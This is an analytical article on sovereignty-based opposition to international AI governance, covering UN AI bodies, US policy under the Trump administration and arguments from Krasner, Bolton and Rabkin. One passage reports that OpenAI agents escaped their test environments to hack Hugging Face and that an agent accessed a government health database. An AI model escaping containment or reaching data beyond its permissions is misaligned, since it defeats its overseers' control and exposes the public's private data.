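# National sovereignty and anti-globalist opposition to international AI governance

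## Sovereignty, delegation and the international bodies that deal with AI

International AI governance consists of the rules, institutions and procedures that states use to try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. It includes summit declarations, UN reports, voluntary codes for companies, and proposals for treaties that would send inspectors into data centres. Some governments and political movements oppose all or part of this because it would move decisions about a strategic technology out of national control. Many of them call what they oppose "globalism", by which they mean putting international institutions and elites above nations. The United States government has been the most powerful opponent since 2025. China, the European Union and many developing countries also make sovereignty claims, often while supporting international rules.

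How much control a state gives up depends on what it agrees to. It gives up almost none by sending a delegate to a conference, but a great deal by letting a foreign body set limits for its laboratories. People on both sides tend to use "sovereignty" for everything in between, so it helps to separate the word's meanings first.

### Four meanings of sovereignty

In ordinary use, sovereignty is a state's supreme authority within its territory and its freedom from outside rule. The political scientist Stephen Krasner, in *Sovereignty* (1999), argued that people use the word for four different things:

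- *Domestic sovereignty* is the organisation of authority inside a state and the control that authority really has. A government that cannot make an AI company on its own soil obey the law is short of it.
- *Interdependence sovereignty* is the ability to control what crosses the border. For AI that means chips, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which can travel as a file).
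- *International legal sovereignty* is recognition by other states as an independent state, which brings with it the capacity to sign treaties.
- *Westphalian sovereignty*, named after the peace of 1648, is the exclusion of outsiders from a state's own structures of authority.

A state can have one of these without another. Taiwan, for example, runs its own affairs and keeps other governments out of them, but most states do not recognise it.

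A state that signs an AI treaty exercises its international legal sovereignty, since it needs recognition to sign one. The treaty could strengthen or weaken its domestic and interdependence sovereignty, since the government might learn of foreign projects that could harm its people, or might lose the freedom to set its own export rules. The main loss is of Westphalian sovereignty. Once a foreign inspector can enter a data centre, or an international committee can decide which AI projects come under scrutiny, outsiders have a say in matters that the national government used to settle alone. Opponents of AI treaties usually mean this kind of sovereignty when they use the word.

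Krasner thought the Westphalian rule had never held very firmly. He argued that leaders have usually respected one another's legal recognition but have treated the right to exclude outside authority as flexible. The book's subtitle, "Organized Hypocrisy", refers to norms that endure although rulers keep breaking them.

Krasner also distinguished the ways this happens. A ruler may join a convention and accept outside scrutiny whatever other states do, as with human rights treaties. A ruler may make a contract, which limits the state only as long as the other parties keep their side. Or a stronger state may coerce a weaker one into agreement or impose its terms. An AI agreement among willing states would be a contract, unlike the weapons inspections that the UN Security Council forced on Iraq in the 1990s. Given these precedents, it is hard to argue that any outside say over AI would end a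 long history of full independence. The precedents do not make a further concession harmless, though, and a small state that signs because its only chip supplier insists on it has not contracted very freely.

### Sovereignty costs, hard law and soft law

A sovereignty cost is the decision-making power a state gives up by accepting an international commitment. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a standard account of how commitments differ, describes three dimensions. *Obligation* is whether the commitment legally binds the state. *Precision* is how exactly the rules define the conduct they require. *Delegation* is how much authority the state gives a third party to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make new rules.

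Obligation, precision and delegation vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water binds its parties and is quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War accord on European security, was moderately precise and expressly not binding. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is strong on all three, and a tribunal can rule on its members' obligations.

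Scholars speak of *hard law* where obligation, precision and delegation are all high, and of *soft law* where one or more of them is weak. Breaking a promise has worse consequences for a state under hard law, especially with an outside judge watching, so other states have better reason to believe the promise. This matters most where states would gain from cheating. According to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a proposal for a global approach to AI regulation, hard law also limits states' freedom of action, may have severe consequences for sovereignty, and adapts badly when circumstances change. Soft law is easier to negotiate, and the parties keep more control over their cooperation.

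Rigid rules are a problem in AI because the field changes so quickly. A standing body could revise them, but states would have to delegate that power to it and so give up more sovereignty.

Vague treaty wording gives discretion to whoever interprets the treaty, whether that is the states themselves or a court or agency. Abbott and colleagues give the example of the 1998 Rome conference that approved the charter of the International Criminal Court, where the United States pressed for clear and specific definitions of each crime to avoid any broad delegation to the court.

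Opponents of international AI rules often object to soft law as well, and some evidence supports them, since nonbinding commitments have sometimes led to binding ones. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was aspirational, but a binding covenant with modest institutions followed it. In 1985 states signed a convention on the ozone layer that consisted mostly of general promises, and two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set precise and binding rules. Soft law can also enter legislation directly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act uses a definition of an AI system that came from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

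Still, hardening is not automatic. Abbott and colleagues cite the whaling regime, whose level of legalization has stayed roughly constant, and the exchange-rate system, which became less legalized when states moved from fixed to floating rates. The human rights covenant and the Montreal Protocol also bound only the states that accepted them. A government that fears hardening can refuse ratification, the formal act by which a state accepts a treaty.

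### A ladder of delegation

Abbott and colleagues rank the powers that states give to international bodies, from providing a forum for negotiations to binding regulation and central enforcement. A simpler scale for AI has five levels.

| Step | What the state agrees to do | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | Attend meetings, perhaps sign a political declaration | Time, and some embarrassment if it later acts against its own words |
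| Reporting | Tell others what it or its companies are doing | Secrecy about whatever it reports |
| Common standards | Use shared definitions, tests or limits | The freedom to set those rules differently |
| Inspectors | Let outsiders check on its territory | Sole control over who enters and what they see |
| A body that can change the rules | Obey rules that the body alters later | The final say over its own future obligations |

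The order is only rough. A binding safety standard may hurt a country's companies more than a visit from inspectors would, while a government with secret military projects may object more to the inspectors. But the top level, where a body can change the rules, does differ in kind from the rest. A government can read its obligations under a fixed treaty before ratifying it, but if the rules can change, nobody knows at signing how large the commitment will become. Treaty drafters can reduce this uncertainty by letting states opt out of each change or by requiring their consent, and Abbott and colleagues rank such arrangements just below regulations that bind outright.

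### What the existing bodies can and cannot do

The international bodies that now deal with AI are near the bottom of this ladder. Governments have held AI summits at Bletchley Park in Britain (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), none of them based on a treaty. The host negotiates a declaration and each government decides whether to sign it, but a signature is a political promise without legal force. A summit can draw attention to a problem, commission reports and persuade companies to make public commitments, but it cannot require governments to act or check whether they have done so.

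The General Assembly created the UN's two AI bodies in a single resolution on 26 August 2025, without a vote. The United States could have forced one. At the same meeting, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, it demanded a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. It later voted against the list of members for one of the AI bodies. Iraq, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries and China, urged support for the AI resolution and stressed sovereignty, equity and transparency, which shows that countries can invoke sovereignty to support a UN body as well as to oppose one.

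The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI a narrow mandate. The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and issue one summary report a year. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may present evidence to governments but not tell them how to respond. The Panel has no power under the mandate to demand data from companies or states, and its work excludes military AI.

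A body of this kind can still have influence. In the Panel's preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, the members said that governments need scientific evidence to act well, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. Yoshua Bengio, one of the two Co-Chairs, said at the release that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported. Both statements make some policies look more urgent than others, though neither prescribes a policy. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that such a panel loses its authority unless it takes account of political realities, as governments want, while keeping its scientists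 free from political influence.

The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting of at most two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, technology companies, academics and civil society took part in the first, in Geneva in July 2026. Two Co-Chairs pick the main topics and write a summary, which creates no obligations. The Dialogue will come closest to negotiation in 2027, when the Co-Chairs of the New York meeting must consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding 2024 UN text on digital cooperation. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) proposes that the new Co-Chairs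 use the Panel's work to guide the 2027 consultations. Anyone worried about non-binding rules becoming binding would watch this link between scientific findings and talks among governments, though for now it leads only to further discussion.

The Security Council is the one UN organ that can bind states on matters of peace and security. The United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based, each hold a veto, so either can block a binding decision on AI.

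Outside the UN, the G7 group of rich democracies agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. Since February 2025, companies have been able to use an OECD framework to publish reports on how they follow the code. This reporting, the second step of the ladder, is voluntary. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty binds only the states that ratify it and does not provide for international inspectors in data centres.

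### A hypothetical agreement on training runs

Much of the quarrel over sovereignty concerns agreements that nobody has signed. People who want limits on the computing power behind AI mostly want them in treaties, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), while others expect ratification to fail for years to come and prefer resolutions, codes and standards. A simple invented treaty makes the arguments easier to compare. Call it the training-run agreement. A training run is the process in which a developer's chips adjust a model's weights to fit large amounts of data, and the number of arithmetic operations it takes is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. The agreement has three terms:

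1. Each party declares in advance every training run on its territory that will use more than 10²⁵ operations.
2. Each party admits international inspectors to the data centres involved, so that they can check the declarations.
3. A technical body may lower the threshold, and the new figure binds every party without a fresh ratification.

The agreement allows a country to train any model it likes as long as it declares the run and lets inspectors in. Running 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would reach the threshold in about a month.

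Real proposals set thresholds both above and below this figure. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical thresholds. Licensing or monitoring begins at 10²² operations in the strictest and at 10²⁵ in two others. Outright prohibition begins between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷.

The invented terms are fairly close to those of a published draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under that draft, states report training runs above a monitoring threshold to a technical body before starting them, inspectors must approve each run in writing, and the technical body may modify the thresholds. The draft is much stricter than the training-run agreement because it forbids runs above a higher limit and restricts monitored runs to techniques on an approved list. It also bars inspectors from carrying data or storage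 devices out of a facility.

Inspectors are useful because a declaration is only as reliable as the party that makes it. Regulators that have used computing thresholds so far have relied on developers' own figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical check on whether those figures are accurate or whether developers have disclosed every run.

There is also a technical reason for the power to lower the threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that dangerous training may become possible with ever smaller runs, because better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less computation. A treaty with a fixed threshold would gradually stop covering the dangerous training it was meant to address.

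For a government that guards its sovereignty, this is nevertheless the hardest term to accept. Suppose the body cut the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²². Ten of the chips in the example above could then reach it in a month. A treaty that began with a handful of very large companies would now cover university departments and small firms, and no national legislature would have voted on the change. The alternative is for the states themselves to renegotiate the thresholds as the technology advances. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes this arrangement for a related scheme built on controls inside the chips. Each government would keep its say over every change, but it would have to wait for the others to agree, and some of them may have good reasons to stall.

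## How the United States turned against multilateral AI safety commitments

No American government has accepted international AI inspectors or an international body that can change AI rules, so the United States had no commitments of that kind to abandon. Until January 2025 it supported nonbinding measures such as UN resolutions, summit declarations and voluntary codes, and its diplomats drafted some of the texts. The second Trump administration came to oppose much of this work, especially at the UN. Its officials have often expressed stronger opposition in speeches than the administration has in formal acts, and for several months in 2025 the speeches and acts conflicted.

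### American policy before January 2025

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, its first on AI in general. The United States drafted it and led the negotiations. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of a Security Council debate, records Sierra Leone's foreign minister recalling that 120 states co-sponsored the resolution and all 193 members joined the consensus. The resolution encouraged governments to develop safeguards and called on them not to use AI systems they could not operate in line with human rights law. It created no legal obligations or institution.

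President Joe Biden had gone further at home with an executive order of 30 October 2023, which required companies to notify the US government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. That threshold is ten times the one in the hypothetical training-run agreement. Companies reported to the Commerce Department, so no foreign government gained any say. Biden also told the State Department to work with allies on an international framework for managing AI's risks, partly by persuading them to back voluntary commitments like those American companies had already made.

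The Commerce Department also set up an AI Safety Institute to test models. In September 2024, the United States joined the consensus on the Global Digital Compact, in which the General Assembly decided to create the scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. In November, it hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. When it held the Security Council presidency that December, it made a briefing on AI a signature event, and the United Nations announced that Secretary of State Antony Blinken would chair it. The closest the United States came to binding international law was the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which it signed in September 2024 but did not ratify.

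### The first six months of the Trump administration

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a new order that made American dominance in AI the policy goal and called for an action plan. The revocation ended the duty to report large training runs and the instruction to American diplomats to build a framework for managing risk. It did not take the United States out of any international agreement, because Biden's order had not created one.

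In early February Trump also ordered a review of American membership in all international organisations. The review did not affect AI bodies until almost a year later.

Vice President JD Vance gave the first full statement of the new policy at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He complained that European laws on online content and data protection burdened American companies, and warned other governments against tying themselves to authoritarian suppliers of technology. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

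Vance still asked for international regulatory regimes, but ones that would foster AI technology rather than strangle it. He objected mostly to the content of the rules and to the Europeans who wrote them, and said much less about whether a body like the UN should deal with AI at all. Objections to such bodies dealing with AI came to dominate American statements only later.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Center kept much of the institute's work, including testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and making voluntary testing agreements with developers. Lutnick also directed it to represent American interests against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. The institute had earlier convened a network for shared safety testing, and the Center could support such testing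 while resisting other countries' rules, because a common method for testing models does not oblige anyone to regulate them.

### The international part of the AI Action Plan

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The last of its three parts covers diplomacy and security, and most of it concerns exports of American AI to allies and controls on chip sales to rivals. A short passage on international governance bodies, under a heading about countering Chinese influence, lists the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for telecommunications) and the organisation that manages internet domain names.

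The administration argued that too many of such bodies' efforts on AI favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct that promoted cultural agendas at odds with American values. In other efforts, it said, Chinese companies had tried to shape the standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It proposed using America's position inside these organisations to argue for approaches that promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence.

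That policy was to stay in international bodies and push for better texts, which makes the later record harder to read as the steady execution of a plan. A day earlier, the State Department had announced that the United States would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, at the end of 2026. UNESCO had adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The department's stated reasons were broader than AI and included what it called a globalist agenda for international development. By the summer of 2025, the government had one policy of contesting AI rules within international bodies and another of leaving bodies it thought ideological, and nobody had said which would apply to the UN's new work on AI.

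### Consent with reservations, August 2025

A month later the General Assembly had to decide on the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue. Spain and Costa Rica had run the eight months of negotiations, so the text was not an American initiative like the resolution of March 2024, though the Assembly cited that resolution among the precedents in the preamble.

The United States let the resolution pass without a vote on 26 August 2025. Its representative then explained the American position in a statement that the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025) preserves in transcript. She thanked Spain and Costa Rica for steering the text so ably to consensus. Then she set out reservations:

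- Progress in AI comes from human judgment, political freedom and national sovereignty, and the United States would reject efforts by global bodies to assert "undue influence" over AI governance.
- The United States regarded the Panel as a non-binding scientific process.
- It saw no need for governments to agree on "common understandings" through the Dialogue, and thought that doing so would spoil the Dialogue as a place for frank discussion.
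- It disassociated itself from the references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, which it called a programme of "soft global governance" inconsistent with American sovereignty.

In August 2025, Argentina opposed the resolution more firmly than the United States did. The United States disassociated itself from a few phrases, which put on record that it did not accept the wording but did not block the text. Argentina disassociated itself from the entire resolution because it had already rejected the Global Digital Compact, from which the resolution came.

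The United States' objection to "common understandings" was the most substantial of the four because it targeted the consultations planned for 2027, the part of the Dialogue closest to negotiation. Its objection to the development goals is harder to reconcile with its recent record, since it had put sustainable development in the title of its own resolution 17 months earlier.

Cost probably played little part. The UN Secretariat estimated staff and other foreseeable expenses at $12,800 for 2025 and $60,000 to $100,000 a year after that. It could not yet estimate the cost of the meetings, and the British representative regretted this, but the Americans did not mention cost in their statement. The European Union supported the resolution, but Denmark, speaking on its behalf, said that the process had been tougher than expected and that the EU was not entirely satisfied with the text.

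### Kratsios at the Security Council, September 2025

In August 2025 the United States promised to resist undue influence, which implies that some influence might be acceptable. Within a month it dropped that qualification. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a Security Council debate on AI on 24 September, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," and extended this to the global governance of AI.

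He argued that broad regulation encourages centralisation, holds back innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He described social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" as ideological fixations that endanger progress. A good future with AI, he said, would depend on the freedom of citizens, cooperation between statesmen and the independence of nations. He offered American exports as an alternative to global governance, so that allies could build "sovereign AI ecosystems" with secure American technology.

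The Panel and the Dialogue had no power to impose centralised control, and Kratsios did not mention either of them. But other speakers did ask for more than discussion. Secretary-General António Guterres called for coherent global regulatory frameworks and for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons by 2026. Panama's foreign minister said that the world urgently needed an international regulatory framework for developing and deploying AI. Kratsios was therefore answering real proposals, although they were aspirations with no draft treaty, and few of the speakers described a central authority.

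Kratsios announced no new action in his speech, and the United States did not withdraw its consent to the August resolution. The General Assembly launched the Global Dialogue the day after the speech. Kratsios also accepted that states should cooperate on AI, provided they did so through deals and diplomacy among governments.

### The withdrawals of January 2026

Acting on the review he had ordered in February 2025, Trump directed the United States on 7 January 2026 to withdraw from 66 organisations (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The government was to stop participating in and funding 35 non-UN organisations and 31 UN entities (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, 2026). The administration said that many of them promoted "radical climate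 policies, global governance, and ideological programs" that conflicted with American sovereignty and economic strength (JURIST, *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio also cited waste and duplication, and reviews of other bodies were continuing, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

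None of the 66 mainly regulates AI, but several do some work on it. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that coordinate on human rights online, has issued joint statements on AI. The UN's trade and development body publishes research on AI in poorer countries, and the UN University studies AI governance. The list also includes the board through which the heads of UN agencies coordinate. The August resolution had asked the Secretariat to draw on the agencies' AI working group, which reports to that board, when supporting the Panel and the Dialogue.

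Trump's list left out the International Telecommunication Union and the OECD, so the United States stayed in both. The Action Plan had named them as places to argue for American views. The Panel and the Dialogue were not on the list either. The withdrawals hurt the UN in general and removed American money and people from some of the offices connected to its AI work, but they did not amount to a break with international bodies on AI.

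One of the 66, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), is the obvious model for an AI panel. It periodically summarises climate research for governments and, like the AI Panel, describes its reports as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. The administration left it anyway. It had long opposed climate policy, which would explain the decision without any reference to AI. Still, the withdrawal gave reason to doubt that a non-prescriptive mandate would reassure Washington about the AI Panel.

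### The vote on the Panel's members

Guterres had to propose 40 members for the Panel, and the General Assembly had to appoint them, which it would normally have done by consensus. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) describes how the United States asked for a recorded vote on 12 February 2026. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposing it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote.

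Lauren Lovelace began the US mission's explanation with the words "With sovereignty in mind" and strongly objected to establishing the Panel "as currently constituted". She called both the Panel and the Dialogue a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century.

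According to Newsday (2026), she also argued that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, because such regimes wanted to impose their own vision of surveillance societies. She added that the UN had not been transparent in choosing the members. She did support like-minded nations working together on AI in line with shared values, in words taken almost verbatim from the Action Plan.

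Some of these objections are stronger than others. The Panel cannot regulate anything, and the United States did not cede any authority to it by accepting a list of names. Americans hold two of the 40 seats, the most allowed for any nationality and the same number as Chinese experts. But a panel can be biased without having legal power, and this one's reports will inform talks among governments. Ukraine shared the worry about authoritarian influence. It abstained because of the Russian member, who in its view has close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, but it supported the Panel itself and joined a statement welcoming it.

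The record on transparency is mixed. Guterres said he had chosen the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies, including UNESCO. The resolution required a published call with criteria, and candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution did not require the UN to publish how it ranked them. The United States could fairly have asked for that. The United Kingdom made a similar request, asking the new members to publish their working procedures, but still voted for the list.

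The vote had no effect on the Panel, whose members began their terms that day, but it showed how isolated the United States was. American allies in Europe and Asia voted with China and Russia, and even Argentina did not vote against the list. The United States was, however, still helping to run parts of the organisation whose reach it was criticising. At the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American, without a vote, to the unit that inspects the UN's management.

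### What changed between August and February

The Panel's mandate was the same at both meetings. If the Panel exceeded the UN's competence in February 2026, it also did in August 2025, when the United States allowed the resolution to pass while demanding a vote on another text.

One possible explanation is that the Americans had approved a procedure in August but did not see the membership it produced until February. The phrase "as currently constituted" and the complaint about the selection both fit this explanation. But Lovelace also attacked the Dialogue, which has no fixed membership, and the claim of overreach would apply whichever 40 people were chosen.

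American policy towards the UN had also hardened. Kratsios had spoken in September, and five weeks before the vote the United States withdrew from dozens of international bodies in the name of sovereignty. Its officials would have found it awkward to approve another one so soon afterwards. This change in general policy explains the breadth of the February statement better than the list of names does.

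There may also have been a tactical reason. While diplomats were still negotiating the resolution, a government that stayed in the talks could influence the wording, and the final text contained limits that the United States could welcome, including the exclusion of military AI and the ban on prescriptive reports. By February the drafting was over and the Assembly could only accept or reject the list, so the United States could object without losing any concessions.

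The remarks reported from the meeting do not show which of these mattered most. The general hardening seems the most likely main cause, with the list of members as the immediate trigger. Although the US vote changed abruptly, the reversal looks less sudden given the reservations the United States expressed in August, when it cited sovereignty and objected to the most ambitious part of the Dialogue. Its rhetoric changed gradually over those months.

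### From the February vote to the Security Council meeting of September 2026

The United States opposed the UN's bodies but still supported some shared texts. Later in February it signed the declaration of the New Delhi AI summit. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented an American text, the Declaration on AI Opportunity, at a meeting of Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on the supply chains behind AI. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Helberg asked governments to see AI through "the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction. He also criticised countries that try to control every layer of their own AI supply chain. He recommended "innovation sovereignty" instead, by which he meant the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. The administration was by now using sovereignty to argue against other countries' technological independence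 as well as against the UN.

Circumstances were much less favourable to the American position when Kratsios returned to the Security Council on 23 September 2026. In July, a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped its test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government health database. The meeting was the Council's first specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

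The heads of two leading American AI companies spoke in favour of international safeguards. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common testing standards. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that humanity could lose control of the future to AI. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the UK would seek a single set of global safety standards when it led the G20 in 2027.

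Kratsios opposed this, saying that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or constrain it with a new global governance structure. He again invited allies and partners to share in AI's benefits, and warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Gold (2026) pointed out in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that President Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" went further than even Xi Jinping would go.

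Kratsios made a better argument in his second speech than in his first. In 2025 he attacked centralised control, which no UN body had over AI. In 2026 he objected to talks gradually turning into rules, which has happened in other fields and could happen in AI with the help of the 2027 consultations. But the same objection could apply to almost any useful discussion among governments, since it might lead to an agreement. Amodei's request for common testing standards could be met by a technical arrangement that gives no international body any power over states.

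As in 2025, Kratsios's speech stated policy and had no legal effect. The meeting was a briefing, and the United States did not have to use its veto. It was still open to agreements on AI risk with other governments, even China, its main rival. The Center on International Cooperation listed a narrow deal between the two countries on AI incidents among that week's developments.

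## The US government's argument that AI should be governed nationally

At the Security Council, Michael Kratsios mostly described what the United States rejected. When he led the American delegation to the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, he also told other governments what to do instead. His speech there, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), gave the administration's fullest account of why nations should govern AI themselves.

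### The argument of the Delhi speech

His argument has four premises, though he did not number them:

1. AI governance has to serve the needs and interests of particular people, so it "must be local".
2. International efforts are either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination.
3. Worries about risk become excuses for bureaucracy and central control, which make it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny.
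4. A focus on speculative risks protects the companies already in the lead and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

Kratsios concluded that each country should make its own rules and quickly adopt the best technology it can get. He supported some regulation because, he said, people need to trust AI before they will use it, and rules that protect the public help earn that trust. He wanted those rules to cover particular uses and industries and to build on existing law.

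The case for local rules is convincing for most uses of AI. A hospital in Kerala and a bank in Ohio face different laws and different risks, and a committee in Geneva is unlikely to understand either better than local officials. The case is less convincing for the development of the models. Kratsios said that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them are outside the United States. American companies, under American law, therefore make decisions that affect hundreds of millions of foreigners. Foreign governments can regulate or block the products at home, but they have little say in how a company trains and tests its models.

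Measures such as shared testing methods and accident reports would be more than symbolic, yet would take little control away from governments. Kratsios himself announced an initiative in Delhi to develop standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), though he wanted industry to lead it. His later warning about drift towards global governance is the strongest objection to such measures, but it is a reason to examine the terms of each arrangement before rejecting it.

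Kratsios gave the least support for his claim about tyranny. A stronger version would be that authoritarian governments would try hard to capture any body with the power to decide who may train the most capable models, and that no electorate could vote that body out. This is a serious objection to an international licensing authority, but a much weaker one to an exchange of accident reports. National governments can also use safety as an excuse for control, and they already have police forces to enforce it.

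He also warned that fear could keep people from using AI, as it had kept them from using nuclear power for decades. But national licensing, high costs and local opposition slowed nuclear construction far more than the International Atomic Energy Agency, which does not license plants. The example therefore supports a warning against overcautious regulation at any level, including the national one.

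The claim about incumbents rests on a real problem. A safety report may cost a small company nearly as much as it costs a large one, which makes it a heavier burden for the small company. How much this matters depends on the threshold at which companies must report. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations, as in the hypothetical training-run agreement, would exempt almost every small company until someone lowered it.

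Kratsios said that shortages of money and technical skill hold back developing countries in particular. International AI rules cause neither shortage. The only government measure he blamed for keeping countries out was the Biden administration's "diffusion framework" for AI exports, which had placed India in a second tier of buyers before Trump repealed it.

### Bolton and Rabkin on law and the nation

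The Delhi speech does not explain very well why authority should rest with national governments rather than provincial or global ones. Conservative American writers had worked out an answer long before anyone proposed an AI treaty.

John Bolton, later Trump's national security adviser, divided Americans into two parties in *Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?* (Bolton, 2000). The "Globalists" were a small, educated group of academics, journalists, campaigners and officials. The "Americanists" were nearly everyone else. He thought most Americanists had never considered global governance and would reject it once somebody explained it. He admitted that this division was oversimplified.

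Bolton's main concern was popular sovereignty, a people's right to decide its own laws through its own politics. His example was the death penalty. Americans had argued about it for decades and had broadly kept it, yet a UN investigator came to examine the practice, and human rights groups cited a treaty on consular relations to try to stop an execution in Virginia. Bolton thought opponents of the death penalty were using international institutions to get around a democratic decision.

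Bolton made a similar complaint about non-governmental organisations (NGOs) at international conferences. In a democracy, the winners of an election gain the right to negotiate for the whole country, including the people who voted against them. When NGOs join the negotiations almost as equals of governments, the losers get what Bolton called a "second bite at the apple". He expected that businesses would demand one too, and that this would further weaken national decision-making.

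This complaint also applies to AI. Companies and civil society groups took part in the first Global Dialogue, and a group that failed to get limits on training runs through Congress could press for them in the Dialogue instead. In *Building Global Democracy*, published in the same journal issue as Bolton's essay, Slaughter (2000) agreed that NGOs do not necessarily represent the world's peoples. She wrote that governments do, especially elected legislators, and suggested that the UN host networks of national legislators. Her proposal would address the influence of unelected campaigners, but a country could still be outvoted by others.

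The political scientist Jeremy Rabkin argued in *Law Without Nations?* (2005) that no international body has the standing to legislate for states that disagree. The philosopher Thomas Nagel reconstructed the argument in *The Need for Nations*, a review in The New Republic. On this account, a state can legitimately enforce laws without each citizen's agreement because its citizens share a constitution and have enough interests and values in common to accept one authority for settling their disputes. That authority must also remain politically accountable to them. Rabkin held that the world has no comparable social contract and cannot have one. States can still make treaties where a common rule serves them all, and they keep such treaties because a state that cheats can expect the others to cheat in return.

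Rabkin's principle applies differently to different terms of the training-run agreement. Declaring large runs and admitting inspectors are promises that each state makes for itself and can stop keeping if the others cheat, so these terms look like an ordinary treaty. But if a technical body could lower the threshold, it would bind countries that had opposed the change. Rabkin worried about the World Trade Organization for a related reason. Its members agreed unanimously to its treaties, but the organisation interprets them, and it can condemn an American statute and get the US government to change it. His principle gives no reason to oppose the UN's scientific Panel, because the Panel makes no law.

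Nagel's best reply was to ask why states can't use a treaty to delegate authority to an international body voluntarily, without creating a sovereign above them. Members of the European Union have done this, and any of them may leave. A legislature that ratifies such a treaty has given its consent. But leaving is a clumsy remedy, because voters may have to give up the whole agreement to escape one decision they dislike, whereas they can replace their own government at the next election.

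Nagel also conceded that free trade was the only area where common interests had reliably outweighed conflicting ones, and he reluctantly agreed with Rabkin that law above the state lacked a sound basis in matters of war and peace. AI resembles both trade and war, because every government has an interest in preventing an accident that nobody can contain, but the same models may give one army an advantage over another.

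### "Real AI sovereignty" and "innovation sovereignty"

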